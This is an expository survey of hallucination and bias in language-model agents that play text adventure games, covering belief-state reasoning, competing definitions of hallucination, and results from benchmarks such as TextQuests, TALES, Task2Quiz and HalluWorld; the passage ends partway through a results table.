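# Hallucination and Bias in the Decisions of Language-Model Agents That Play Text Games

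## Text games, language-model agents, and what counts as hallucination or bias

A text game is a computer program that describes a world in words and lets a player act in it by typing commands. The genre, interactive fiction, became popular in the early 1980s. Machine-learning researchers later used these games to test agents, because they require memory, planning and exploration but involve only text. Today the player is often a language model. Such models sometimes act on beliefs about the game that are false or unsupported by anything they have read, which researchers call hallucination. They also favor certain choices without evidence for doing so, which is bias.

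An invented example shows how play goes. The player types the lines that begin with an angle bracket, and the program prints the rest.

```
Study
A desk with three drawers (top, middle, bottom) stands under the
window. A wooden chest sits in the corner. The drawers and the chest
are closed. The door to the north is locked. A note lies on the desk.
```

> read note
"The key is in the desk. Try the top drawer first."

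> open top drawer
The top drawer is empty.

> take key
You can't see any key here.
```

Behind the text, a game engine holds the world state, which is all the facts about the game at that moment. Suppose the player hasn't yet seen the key in the bottom drawer or the lamp in the chest. The engine checks each command against the world state, and `take key` fails because the key is still out of sight. A valid command, which papers often call an "admissible action", is one that the engine can carry out in the current state. In *TextWorld*, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) point out that the things a player could type far outnumber the valid commands. The game's replies can also be ambiguous, since "taken" might follow an attempt to take a blue key or a red apple.

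Much of the research uses three collections of games. TextWorld, a software library by Côté and colleagues, generates games of a chosen size and records their exact state. *ALFWorld* (2020) turns the household chores of an earlier visual benchmark into text, with goals such as putting a pillow on an armchair. The version in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the agent only ten kinds of command. The Infocom games are commercial adventures from the 1980s, including *Zork*. *TextQuests* (2025), by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, uses 25 of these games, which can take a human player over 30 hours.

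### The agent loop

A language-model agent is a program that runs in a loop. It gives the model the latest observation, the model writes a command, and the game carries out the command and returns the next observation. In many agents, the model can also write a thought before it acts, a step that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced.

In their notation, the agent at step t has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t), which contains all observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action from a distribution π(a_t | c_t). A thought counts as another kind of action. It doesn't change the game or get a response from it, but it is added to the context that the model reads at the next step. For example, the agent in the study might write that the top drawer is empty, so the key must be in one of the other two, and then issue `open middle drawer`.

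Phan and colleagues run the Infocom games in much this way. At every turn, the model receives the complete history of observations, reasoning and commands, then writes brief reasoning followed by a single command, for at most 500 steps. The agent's own sentences therefore come back to it as input. If the model wrongly writes that it has found the key, that statement stays in the context alongside the game's replies, and the model has to determine which to rely on.

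Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts improve performance. Yao and colleagues reported that, with one or two worked examples in the prompt, their method beat systems trained on thousands of task instances in ALFWorld by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the thoughts. This matters for the study of hallucination because a written thought is the easiest evidence to obtain of what an agent believes, but it may not have produced the agent's command.

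### What the player can know

A text game is a partially observable Markov decision process because the player never sees the world state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines such a process by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two probability rules. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The observation rule O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the player then sees observation o.

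An ideal player keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and revises it after each move:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

For each candidate state s′, the formula adds up the probabilities of the ways the world could have reached s′, multiplies the total by the chance of the observation the player received, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

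Suppose that after reading the note, the player assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the key being in the top, middle and bottom drawers. The player opens the top drawer and finds it empty. Opening a drawer does not move the key, so the sum in the formula leaves these probabilities unchanged, and only the observation rule changes them.

| Where the key might be | Belief before | Chance of seeing an empty top drawer | Product | Belief after |
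| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top drawer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle drawer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bottom drawer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.5, the chance of finding the drawer empty, and dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. If the middle drawer is also empty, the same step gives the bottom drawer a probability of 1.

That zero depends on commands working reliably. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a row of four squares and goes the wrong way one time in ten. It starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the three squares that are not the goal. After a move east that does not reach the goal, those probabilities become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the agent cannot rule out any of the three squares until it reaches the goal. TextWorld's games, as Côté and colleagues released them, have no such noise,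 so one look into a drawer shows what is there and a second look has no value. Other text games do have noise (a climb might succeed only three times in four), so a second try can be sensible.

A player needs memory to do any of this. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a player who reacts only to the latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same and tends to get trapped in loops.

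A ReAct-style agent has no component that computes the formula. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes a belief state in its formal account of the agent loop, but researchers have to infer what that state contains. They can read the agent's thoughts, identify the assumptions behind a command, or use a probe, which is a question to the model about the world whose correct answer is computed from the world state. The formula gives what a careful reader of the same transcript would believe, which is the standard for judging the agent's beliefs.

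### Four failures in the same room

Suppose the beliefs are 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent writes "I have the key" and types `unlock door`. This is a hallucination on any definition, because the agent has picked nothing up and no reply from the game could have suggested that it had.

An agent that opens the middle drawer and finds nothing has not made a mistake. The middle drawer was the best choice, with a 0.6 probability of success. A count of unsuccessful actions would include this one, which is a reason not to use such a count to measure hallucination.

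Going back to the top drawer is harder to classify. The agent may believe that the key is in there, despite what it has read. Yao and colleagues show something like this in ALFWorld, where an agent without thoughts does not register that the pepper shaker it is looking for is missing from a sink and keeps issuing commands that presuppose it is there. But an agent might also repeat a command merely because the command is already in its context, whatever it believes about the key, and that would be a repetition bias. The two look identical on the screen, but asking the model where the key could be can help distinguish them. If it answers that the top drawer is empty, a false belief is probably not the explanation.

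Researchers classify this behaviour differently. Yao and colleagues sorted failures on a question-answering task and counted repeated thoughts and actions as reasoning errors, with hallucination as a separate category. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test of hallucination in agents, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) count redoing a completed step as a hallucination.

An agent can also reason correctly and then act against its own reasoning, which is called the knowing-doing gap. For example, it writes that the top drawer is empty and the middle one is the best choice, and then types `open top drawer`. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader category, planning errors, for incorrect actions that follow correct beliefs. The knowing-doing gap includes only those in which the reasoning had already named the right action.

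### Two definitions of hallucination

Liu and colleagues open with a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes. A model reads that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the source. A researcher who works on general question answering might not, since it is true. Their remedy is to make three choices explicit:

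- the reference world, which is the structure of facts and rules that decides what is true;
- the view function, which fixes the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy, which settles which source prevails when two disagree.

Given these, a truth function labels each claim true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one observable claim in it is false.

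In the study, the reference world is the engine's state and the view is the printed text. The conflict policy matters when the game contains unreliable testimony. If the note had read "the key is in the top drawer", it would have contradicted the empty drawer, and a sensible policy ranks what the player saw above what somebody wrote. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that applies this definition, adopts that rule for misleading signposts and notice boards.

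Commands also imply claims. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent clicks a Submit button on a web page whose button is labelled "Confirm Payment", so the click presupposes a button that does not exist. Test designers must decide how much to infer from a command. `take key from middle drawer` presupposes that the key is there, while `open middle drawer` presupposes only that there is such a drawer to open. For thoughts, the wording matters too. "The key is in the middle drawer" is false in this game, but "the key is probably in the middle drawer" is a fair report of a probability of 0.6. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these two kinds of claim as the same.

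Zhang and colleagues define an action as a hallucination when it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observations. Suppose the task is to unlock the door. An agent that ignores the door and tidies the desk is unfaithful to the instructions. An agent that claims to have taken a key it never took is unfaithful to the history. An agent that tries to read a book on the desk, when the description mentions no book, is unfaithful to the current observations.

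They also distinguish hallucinated actions from other wrong actions. A wrong action is any incorrect or suboptimal one, and a hallucinated action is a wrong action caused by fabricated or misperceived context. An agent can also act wrongly without hallucinating because it doesn't know the domain, plans badly (trying to walk without first standing up), or has a context window too short to hold the relevant history.

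The two definitions differ on that last cause. Suppose the agent picks up the key and later puts it down, and the program then trims the turn in which it put the key down. If the agent writes that it still has the key, Liu and colleagues would call the claim a hallucination because it is false in the reference world. But the claim is faithful to everything the agent can still read, and Zhang and colleagues would class any action based on it as an ordinary wrong action because the history was lost.

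The closed chest is the opposite case. The agent has never opened the chest but writes that it contains a lamp, which happens to be true. Because the claim matches the engine's state, it is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition. It is still unfaithful, and so a hallucination by that standard, since nothing in the instructions, the history or the observations mentions a lamp. Zhang and colleagues apply the faithfulness standard to a similar case, in which an office agent answers "1-2 weeks" to a question it has no information about. They class the answer as hallucinated because the context gives no basis for it, regardless of how long the work really took.

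(The chest also makes trouble for the idea that hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong ones. If the agent goes on to type `open chest` and `take lamp`, both commands succeed. They came from fabricated context, and by outcome there was nothing wrong with them.)

In research on summaries, an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that a reader cannot verify from the source but that may be true. If the reference world were limited to the text that the agent has read, the claim about the lamp would be unknown rather than false, so it would still fall outside Liu and colleagues' definition. HalluWorld is stricter in practice. It includes questions for which the evidence is insufficient and the right answer is "can't determine", and it scores a definite answer to these as an error. The definition and the scoring may be compatible, because answering "a lamp" to such a question falsely implies that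 the evidence settles it.

Lin and colleagues define hallucination far more broadly. They include plans that look plausible but are logically flawed, even sub-goals in the wrong order, so an agent that tries to unlock a door before looking for the key could count as hallucinating. Under the narrower definitions, this is bad planning. The narrower definitions seem more useful, because a hallucination rate that includes bad plans doesn't show whether the agent had the facts right.

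For games, it makes sense to define a hallucination as a claim, stated in words or presupposed by a command, that contradicts the world state or has no support in what the agent was given. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these two tests produced it. Testing for falsity requires access to the true state, which a game engine provides. Testing for support, or faithfulness, requires only the record of what the agent was given and did, so it also works for websites and office software. However, somebody has to judge whether the support is there, and Zhang and colleagues use another language model to do so.

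### Bias

A bias is a systematic tilt in choice that the evidence in the episode does not justify. (Prejudice about groups of people is a separate matter, called "social bias.") An agent can be biased even when its beliefs are accurate, and a single move does not reveal a bias. If the middle drawer is the more likely place, at 0.6 against 0.4 for the bottom drawer, an agent should pick the middle one, even a hundred times in a row. To find a bias, an experimenter has to change the evidence and keep everything else the same. If the bottom drawer now has the 0.6, and the agent still picks the middle one run after run even though a probe shows that it has the odds right, then something other than the evidence is driving the choice.

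Expectations from outside the game can help an agent play. Keys tend to be in drawers, and Côté and colleagues list common sense about everyday objects among the things a player needs. An expectation becomes a bias when it keeps influencing the agent's choices after evidence in the game contradicts it.

Both kinds of error become a safety concern when the text a model writes is itself an action. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated office in which an agent wrongly assumed that it had switched to another colleague's chat and sent one person's password to someone else. Researchers can study such failures in text games, where the worst outcome is a lost game. Shi (2025), in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, recommends using these games to work on reliability safely before agents act in the real world.

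## What agents get wrong when they play whole games

The simplest way to look for these errors is to let an agent play a game from the start, record how far it gets, and read the transcript. Newer models get further. In June 2026, James reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that recent models all failed a small home-made adventure with ten rooms, three keys to collect, and a room that rotates when the player turns a crank, whose handle is in another room. In August, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved the game for the first time, as described in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (2026). Commercial adventures are far longer, and the fullest results on those come from 2025 models.

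### Progress in the Infocom games

Phan and colleagues had each model play each of their 25 Infocom games twice, once without hints and once with the official hint booklet in its context. The booklets contain graded, often cryptic hints but no step-by-step solution. For the dam in *Zork I*, for example, the hints are that the player can turn the bolt, needs the wrench to do so, and must first activate the control panel. Both times, the models also received the text of the printed extras from the game's box, because some puzzles depend on them.

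The games keep their own scores, but these partly reward exploration, and *The Witness* has as many as 30 endings. Phan and colleagues therefore labelled checkpoints in each game, which are the puzzles and milestones that a player has to get past to finish. Progress in game g is the largest percentage of checkpoints that the agent has completed at any step t:

P_g = max over t of (100 × checkpoints completed at step t ÷ checkpoints in game g)

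The overall result is the average of P_g over the 25 games. (The benchmark also reports a harm score for the same runs.)

The maximum matters because agents can return to earlier points in the game. The program saves the game after every command, and typing `restore 120` returns the agent to step 120. If an agent completes nine of a game's 20 checkpoints, then restores a save from when it had completed six and gets no further, its progress is still 45%.

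| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Games finished with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 0 |

No model finished any game without hints. With hints, GPT-5 finished five games. A finished game counts as 100% progress, so its other 20 games must have averaged 62.5%. Allowing more steps helped only a little. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 play for 800 steps instead of 500, its progress rose to 41.2% without hints and 74.7% with them.

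Later models have probably done better, though the published figures make this hard to check. By late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led an index of text abilities that includes text-adventure play, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The index averages five benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the model played text adventures.

A hint booklet mostly supplies solutions to puzzles and has no information about where the agent left its lamp or what it is carrying. GPT-5 gained 32 points from the hints, so a good part of the progress it failed to make without them must have been due to hard puzzles rather than false beliefs about the state of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 mini score within a point of one another without hints, but up to 28 points apart with them. If a model can't solve the puzzle in front of it, its score doesn't measure how well it keeps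 track of the world.

Some mistakes matter only because a player can't undo them. After 500 steps, the difference between runs with and without saves was more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% for Grok 3 mini. But saves also complicate the agent's record of the game. Suppose the agent takes a key at step 60 and then restores step 50. The key is back where it was, but the context still contains the game's reply, "Taken." If the agent now believes it has the key, its belief is false, though based on a real line in the transcript. To avoid this error, the agent has to work out which parts of its history still describe the current game.

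### Misremembered rooms and missing objects

During a run, the context can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Phan and colleagues observed that as the context grows, models often hallucinate about what they have already done. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. The program never trimmed the context, so the correct room was still in it. The error counts as a hallucination whether the models' recall is checked against the true state of the game or against the history in the context.

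Models also counted objects as picked up when they weren't. Transcripts from ScienceWorld, a set of games based on elementary-school science tasks, show one way this could happen. In *TALES*, a collection of 122 text games, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that typed a pickup command in the wrong form and then left the room without trying again. If the agent mistook the failed command for a successful one, everything it later tried to do with the object was bound to fail. But it might instead have given up on the object, since leaving the room fits either explanation.

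In *Zork I*, Cui and colleagues saw agents try to use things they had seen earlier but that weren't in the current room. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model they examined most closely, sometimes, especially late in a game, based its moves on information about the game that was out of date or had never been true.

Phan and colleagues were most struck by a failure at a cliff in *Wishbringer*. Most models climbed it and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the route they had taken up. For example, a model that went north, east, then up would return by going down, west, then south. Phan and colleagues conclude that models have a fundamental difficulty in building and using a mental map. That may be so, but this failure has at least two possible causes. A model might misremember the climb, which would be a false belief, or it might remember it correctly and make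 a mistake in reversing it. Asking the model to list its last few moves would help to distinguish the two.

Agents also repeat themselves more and produce fewer new plans as the context grows. Some get stuck walking in a loop. Such an agent may be relying on a wrong map of the game, or it may be repeating commands because they already appear often in its context, which is frequency bias. Phan and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't report how often they occur, so their results don't show how much of the lost progress was due to hallucination.

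### Six chatbot configurations in Zork

Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, studied a single game, *Zork I*, with somewhat newer models. The six configurations were Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 at two thinking settings, and Gemini 3. Each played with a short prompt and with a long one based on the game's manual, for up to 500 moves. (The paper reports 40 runs in total. Six configurations, two prompts and five runs of each would make 60.)

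Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, about 75 of the 350 available points. The average across all the models was below 10% of the total. Neither the detailed instructions nor extended thinking made a visible difference.

Five runs are too few to show that the instructions didn't help, as Gerrits acknowledges. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 25 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 16 points. A 95% confidence interval then extends about 36 points in each direction, so an improvement of 20 points, more than a quarter of the best model's average, could easily go undetected.

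Even if the instructions really made no difference, that might be because the models had already learned the same information in training. *Zork* is one of the most famous text games, and a model trained on text about it may not need the instruction to put treasures in the trophy case.

Gerrits also describes what the agents did, and three episodes are worth going through because they are different kinds of error.

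All the chatbots began by opening a mailbox and reading the leaflet inside. On several occasions, ChatGPT later went back to open the mailbox again and found it empty. As with the empty top drawer in the study, the command alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT acted on a false belief. It may have just run out of ideas.

In the second episode, Claude dropped objects in a maze to mark its path. One of them was its lantern, and Claude later entered a dark area with no light. Gerrits considers the marking redundant, since the chatbot could retrace its steps from the chat history. But the rooms of this maze have the same description, and the long prompt includes a warning that going south doesn't always undo going north. A dropped object makes a room recognizable, so the method was sound, but using the lantern for it was poor planning. The error would be a hallucination only if Claude walked into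 the dark believing that it still had the lantern, and Gerrits doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it did.

The third episode comes closest to showing a false belief. Claude had dropped a painting and a bag to be light enough to climb a chimney, so it reached the trophy case with no treasure to put in it. It then opened a trap door, saying it wanted to keep the way down accessible, and went through to fetch what it had left behind. The door crashed shut and somebody barred it. Claude had used the same trap door earlier in the run, so the transcript already contained evidence that it wouldn't stay open.

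Gerrits infers from behaviour like this that the models have very limited metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when a strategy is failing. The paper also suggests that larger models or more training data are unlikely to fix the problem. The data don't support conclusions this strong. The study had no human group, so we don't know how often a person would return to the mailbox on move 200, or what an average beginner would score. Gerrits picked the examples by hand instead of counting errors across all the transcripts. One observation even suggests that Claude could notice a failed strategy, at least sometimes. The prompt allowed models to give up if they were completely stuck, and Claude did so when it appeared to be caught in a circle it couldn't escape.

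Gerrits also reports that the models repeated mistakes from earlier runs, although they had access to their previous chats. It isn't clear whether they consulted those chats, so this is weak evidence about learning. Better evidence comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch AI found no sign that the ability to learn during play had improved over the year.

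### Generated games and games written for people

TALES combines five existing collections of text games, which allows comparison between kinds of games. Four collections are synthetic, and the fifth, Jericho, contains interactive fiction written for human players. Cui and colleagues tested 34 models, using a minimal prompt to request a single short command each turn and suggest typing `help` when stuck. Each run lasted at most 100 steps. The table gives the highest average score, out of 100, that any model reached on each collection.

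| Collection | Games | Average walkthrough (steps) | Best score, ordinary models | Best score, reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld | 10 | 13.7 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33.1 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 5.8 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 41.7 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87.2 | 9.5 | 13.4 |

(Some of the figures for reasoning models come from a single run of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The others average several runs.)

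The drop for Jericho is partly due to the 100-step limit. Even a player who followed the walkthroughs perfectly would collect only 57% of the points in that many steps. A score of 13.4 is a little under a quarter of that maximum, which is still far below the results on the synthetic games.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because ALFWorld has the shortest solutions of all and its scores are below TextWorld's. Cui and colleagues point to its error messages. When a command fails in ALFWorld, the game prints "Nothing happens", whatever the reason. An agent can carry only one object at a time, and the most common failure was to pick up something loosely related to the task and then not realize that it had to put this down before it could take the object it needed. A misspelled command produces the same message, so the agent has to try something else to find out what went wrong. An agent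 that fails to do so hasn't necessarily hallucinated, since the game never states the limit.

Cui and colleagues also included a much simpler game, Simon Says. In the basic version, the game gives the player one action at a time to repeat. In the version with memory, the player gets the whole list at the start and has to carry it out in order, and any mistake restarts the game. With nothing to explore and no puzzle to solve, the player only needs to know how far down the list it is, which is a belief about its own past actions.

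Success in Simon Says had a correlation of 0.83 with success in the rest of the collection across models, so a straight-line fit would account for about 69% of the variation between models. Cui and colleagues present the game as a minimum requirement for the harder ones. The correlation fits that view, but it would also arise if stronger models were better at everything. Most of the top models came close to a perfect score on the hardest version of Simon Says and still did badly in *Zork I*. They could follow a sequence of commands when they were given one, but in *Zork I* they lacked either the sequence itself or the ability to keep track of a changing world, and the scores don't show which.

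### Remembered walkthroughs and other confounds

Models may have been trained on solutions to these games. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect this for *Zork I*, because the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned Zork many times. Gerrits takes the low scores as a sign of little or no contamination. Low scores are weak evidence for that, because a model may have memorized parts of a walkthrough and still be unable to match them to its current position. Cui and colleagues think roughly this happened. In Gerrits's transcript, Claude's output in the maze states that *Zork I* has a specific solution for it, then proposes trying different directions systematically.

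Some evidence suggests that memorized solutions don't account for most of the agents' scores. Adding the hint booklets raised GPT-5's score on the Infocom games by 32 points, but they would have made little difference if it could have recalled the solutions in full. Published walkthroughs exist mainly for games that people play, so contamination should raise scores on Jericho relative to the synthetic games, yet scores on Jericho are lower.

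But even partial memory makes beliefs harder to judge. An agent that remembers where a treasure is can go straight to it and raise its score. Its belief is true but has no support in the transcript, like the lamp in the closed chest. If the agent remembers wrongly, its belief is false. Games that TextWorld generates from scratch reduce this problem, because the training data can't have included a walkthrough for a new game.

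The choice of game also has a large effect on the result. *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, counted the milestones that models reached within a turn limit in four human-written games. Grok 4 reached more milestones than Claude 4 Opus in *9:05* (86% versus 73%) but fewer in *Lockout* (15% versus 30%), so a ranking based on either game alone would be misleading.

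A score that ignored the program around the model would do the same. Phan and colleagues discarded any private thinking beyond the short reasoning that accompanies each command. Cui and colleagues discarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning after every step, and found that the reasoning sometimes contradicted itself from one step to the next. The setup may have caused some of these contradictions, since the model couldn't read its reasoning from the previous step.

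Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that are not text games, show how much this can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a program that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a program that preserved its reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. The model was the same in both cases, but the programs differed in more than one way, so the gain can't be credited to preserved reasoning alone.

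James gave the agent a map that it updated and reread at every step and an inventory it could check, but the models available in June 2026 still lost the ten-room game. Forgetting the layout or what it was carrying probably wasn't the only cause. To find out what an agent believed when it went wrong, researchers have to ask it, in a game whose true state they know.

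## Quizzes on a game world whose true state is known

A game engine's record of its world can serve as the answer key to a quiz. TextWorld might store `in(apple, kitchen)`, which a short program can turn into the question "Where is the apple?" and its correct answer. If the program also logs the player's moves, it can check whether the player ever entered the kitchen. An agent that fails to fetch the apple may never have seen it, may have seen it and forgotten where, or may know where it is but be unable to get there. A quiz can distinguish these cases, which all produce the same game score.

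### Task2Quiz

Siyuan Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, called Task2Quiz, in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* They used TextWorld to generate 30 houses, ten at each of three sizes. The easy houses have three to five rooms, and the hard ones have 16 to 20 rooms and about 30 objects. They locked 40% of the doors or containers in each house, kept the game solvable, and added distractors such as useless keys.

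An agent with a single task might see two rooms out of twenty, so the next step is to find a set of tasks that takes it through the whole house. The program lists every room and object that a player can reach and creates a candidate task for each one. It solves each task and records which rooms and objects the solution involves. Then it repeatedly picks the task that adds the most new coverage, giving objects and interactions more weight than rooms, until the set covers everything. The 30 houses produced 224 tasks. Most are short, and even in the hard houses the average solution takes about six commands.

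The agent attempts all the tasks for a house, each in a fresh copy of it, and then takes the quiz. The quizzes have 1,967 questions in total, all about the game's starting state, so they don't test whether an agent revised its beliefs after, say, moving the apple itself.

Each question has a minimum amount of evidence that the agent must have encountered to answer it. For the apple, the agent must have reached the kitchen. If the log shows that it did, the correct answer is "kitchen". Otherwise, the correct answer is "non-answerable", which the prompt tells the agent to reply when the context doesn't settle the question. A lucky guess of "kitchen" is then wrong, because this part of the quiz tests whether the agent's evidence supports the answer rather than whether the answer is true.

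The two metrics are simple ratios:

task success rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks set

environment understanding score = questions answered correctly ÷ questions asked

The table gives both as percentages for agents that kept their full history in context, and it breaks down the understanding score by question type.

| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
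| Task success | 68.75 | 63.84 | 61.16 | 34.38 |
| Understanding, all questions | 50.23 | 54.25 | 52.41 | 58.55 |
| Location (where is it?) | 62.52 | 68.41 | 62.85 | 63.38 |
| Connectivity (are these places linked?) | 51.66 | 59.48 | 56.40 | 69.87 |
| Direction (which way is it?) | 45.68 | 53.09 | 53.33 | 58.90 |
| Matching (which key fits?) | 43.53 | 49.41 | 38.24 | 44.30 |
| Property (is it locked or open?) | 35.93 | 27.58 | 35.65 | 43.65 |

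Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but scored eight points higher on the quiz. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy houses and far fewer in the larger ones, but its understanding score hardly changed. Siyuan Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent understands about its environment.

### Credit for places the agent never saw

Qwen3-32B's lead may come from exploring little and often answering "non-answerable". Under the rule above, an agent that never leaves the first room of a 20-room house and gives that answer to every question would be correct nearly every time, although it would know almost nothing about the house.

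Let a be the share of questions for which the agent has met the evidence, p its accuracy on those questions, and q its accuracy on the rest. Then

understanding score = a·p + (1 − a)·q

For example, two agents could both have p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. If the first explores enough to make 90 of 100 questions answerable, it gets 45 + 8 = 53 right. If the second makes only 50 answerable, it gets 25 + 40 = 65 right. The second agent scores 12 points more despite knowing 20 fewer facts about the house. Whenever q is larger than p, exploring less raises the score.

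Siyuan Liu and colleagues checked where the correct answers came from and found that the mix of answerable and non-answerable questions varied substantially between models. Agents had usually seen the evidence for location questions, but they had often not visited the places relevant to connectivity and direction questions, and models could frequently be marked correct on those by replying "non-answerable". Qwen3-32B has its biggest leads over GPT-5.1 on these two types, of 18 and 13 points. On location questions, the two models score within a point of each other, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores higher than both.

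This would be expected if Qwen3-32B completed fewer tasks, saw less of each house and got more credit for questions it couldn't answer. An agent can also fail a task after walking through every room, so the explanation isn't proven. But the comparison with GPT-5.1 shouldn't count as evidence that Qwen3-32B, the weaker player, had the better map. GLM-4.6's steady score has the same problem, because an agent that gets stuck in a large house leaves more of the quiz non-answerable. Publishing a, p and q separately for each model would settle whether credit for non-answerable questions explains these scores.

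The rule also complicates the paper's other main conclusion, that agents' reluctance to explore holds them back more than poor recall does. Siyuan Liu and colleagues base this conclusion on the property questions, which had the lowest scores for most models. To learn that a box is locked, an agent has to try to open it, and agents often don't. However, an agent that never touched the box can still get full marks by saying that it doesn't know. Models did badly on property questions whether or not they had seen the evidence, so in many of the non-answerable cases they must have given a definite answer about a box they had never tried. Those answers are hallucinations under the support test, and more exploration would only hide the problem.

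*Theory of Space* (2026) has more direct evidence about exploration because it also tests models when they receive the information passively. It reports that models that can reason about a space when given the information still fail to organize the search for it themselves. The problem was much worse with images than with text.

### Memory systems

A separate memory is a natural remedy for an agent's long and confusing history. Siyuan Liu and colleagues tried three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM, which store material from the agent's experience and retrieve what seems relevant. They paired each system with each of the three models other than GPT-5.1.

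Task success fell in all nine, by between 7 and 22 points. The understanding score fell in seven and rose only with A-MEM, by 0.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.7 points for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the highest understanding score in the study, 60.29%, but completed only 18.3% of its tasks, so the doubts about unexplored places apply here too. Siyuan Liu and colleagues suggest that the memory systems, unlike a plain transcript, summarize events and lose the small details needed to map the house.

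The same systems did somewhat better in *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *EMemBench* had agents play 15 human-written games from Jericho and generated about 80 questions from each agent's own play, such as what the agent did four steps before some event. Qwen3-32B got 44.9% right with its history in context and 51.9% with A-MEM. GPT-5.1 barely changed, from 49.7% to 49.9%. Mem0 lowered both models' scores.

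Mem0's results also show that a total score can hide large differences between question types. With Mem0, GPT-5.1 scored 92.1% on trick questions, such as ones about events that never happened, but 8.7% on questions that required it to combine several steps of its history. With the full transcript, it scored 46.9% and 35.7%, respectively. A memory that returns very little would produce this pattern, because an agent with little information would correctly decline trick questions but also have to decline most others.

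In a second version of the test, Li and colleagues give every agent the same recorded history and the same questions. This removes the advantage of having explored less, but this version no longer tests what an agent finds out for itself.

### HalluWorld

Emmy Liu and colleagues take that second approach in HalluWorld, which puts their definition of a reference world into practice. In the main version, the model doesn't play. It reads a description of what a player has observed and answers questions about it. The largest part of the benchmark uses gridworlds, which are rooms divided into squares, with keys, doors, fire, floodwater and written signs. There are 33 levels and 839 probes, in five categories:

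- perceptual probes ask about something in the current observation, such as how many blue balls are in view;
- memory probes require the model to keep track of things across several observations;
- causal probes ask what follows from an action or what will happen next;
- uncertainty probes test whether the model recognizes that the evidence is insufficient;
- compound probes combine information from several rooms or visits.

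Every answer has a fixed form, such as a number, a coordinate, or "can't determine", so a program can check it against the simulator's state without a language model as judge. The table gives hallucination rates in the gridworlds as percentages. Of the models here, only GPT-5.5 used extended thinking.

| Model | Perceptual | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty | Compound | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
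| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
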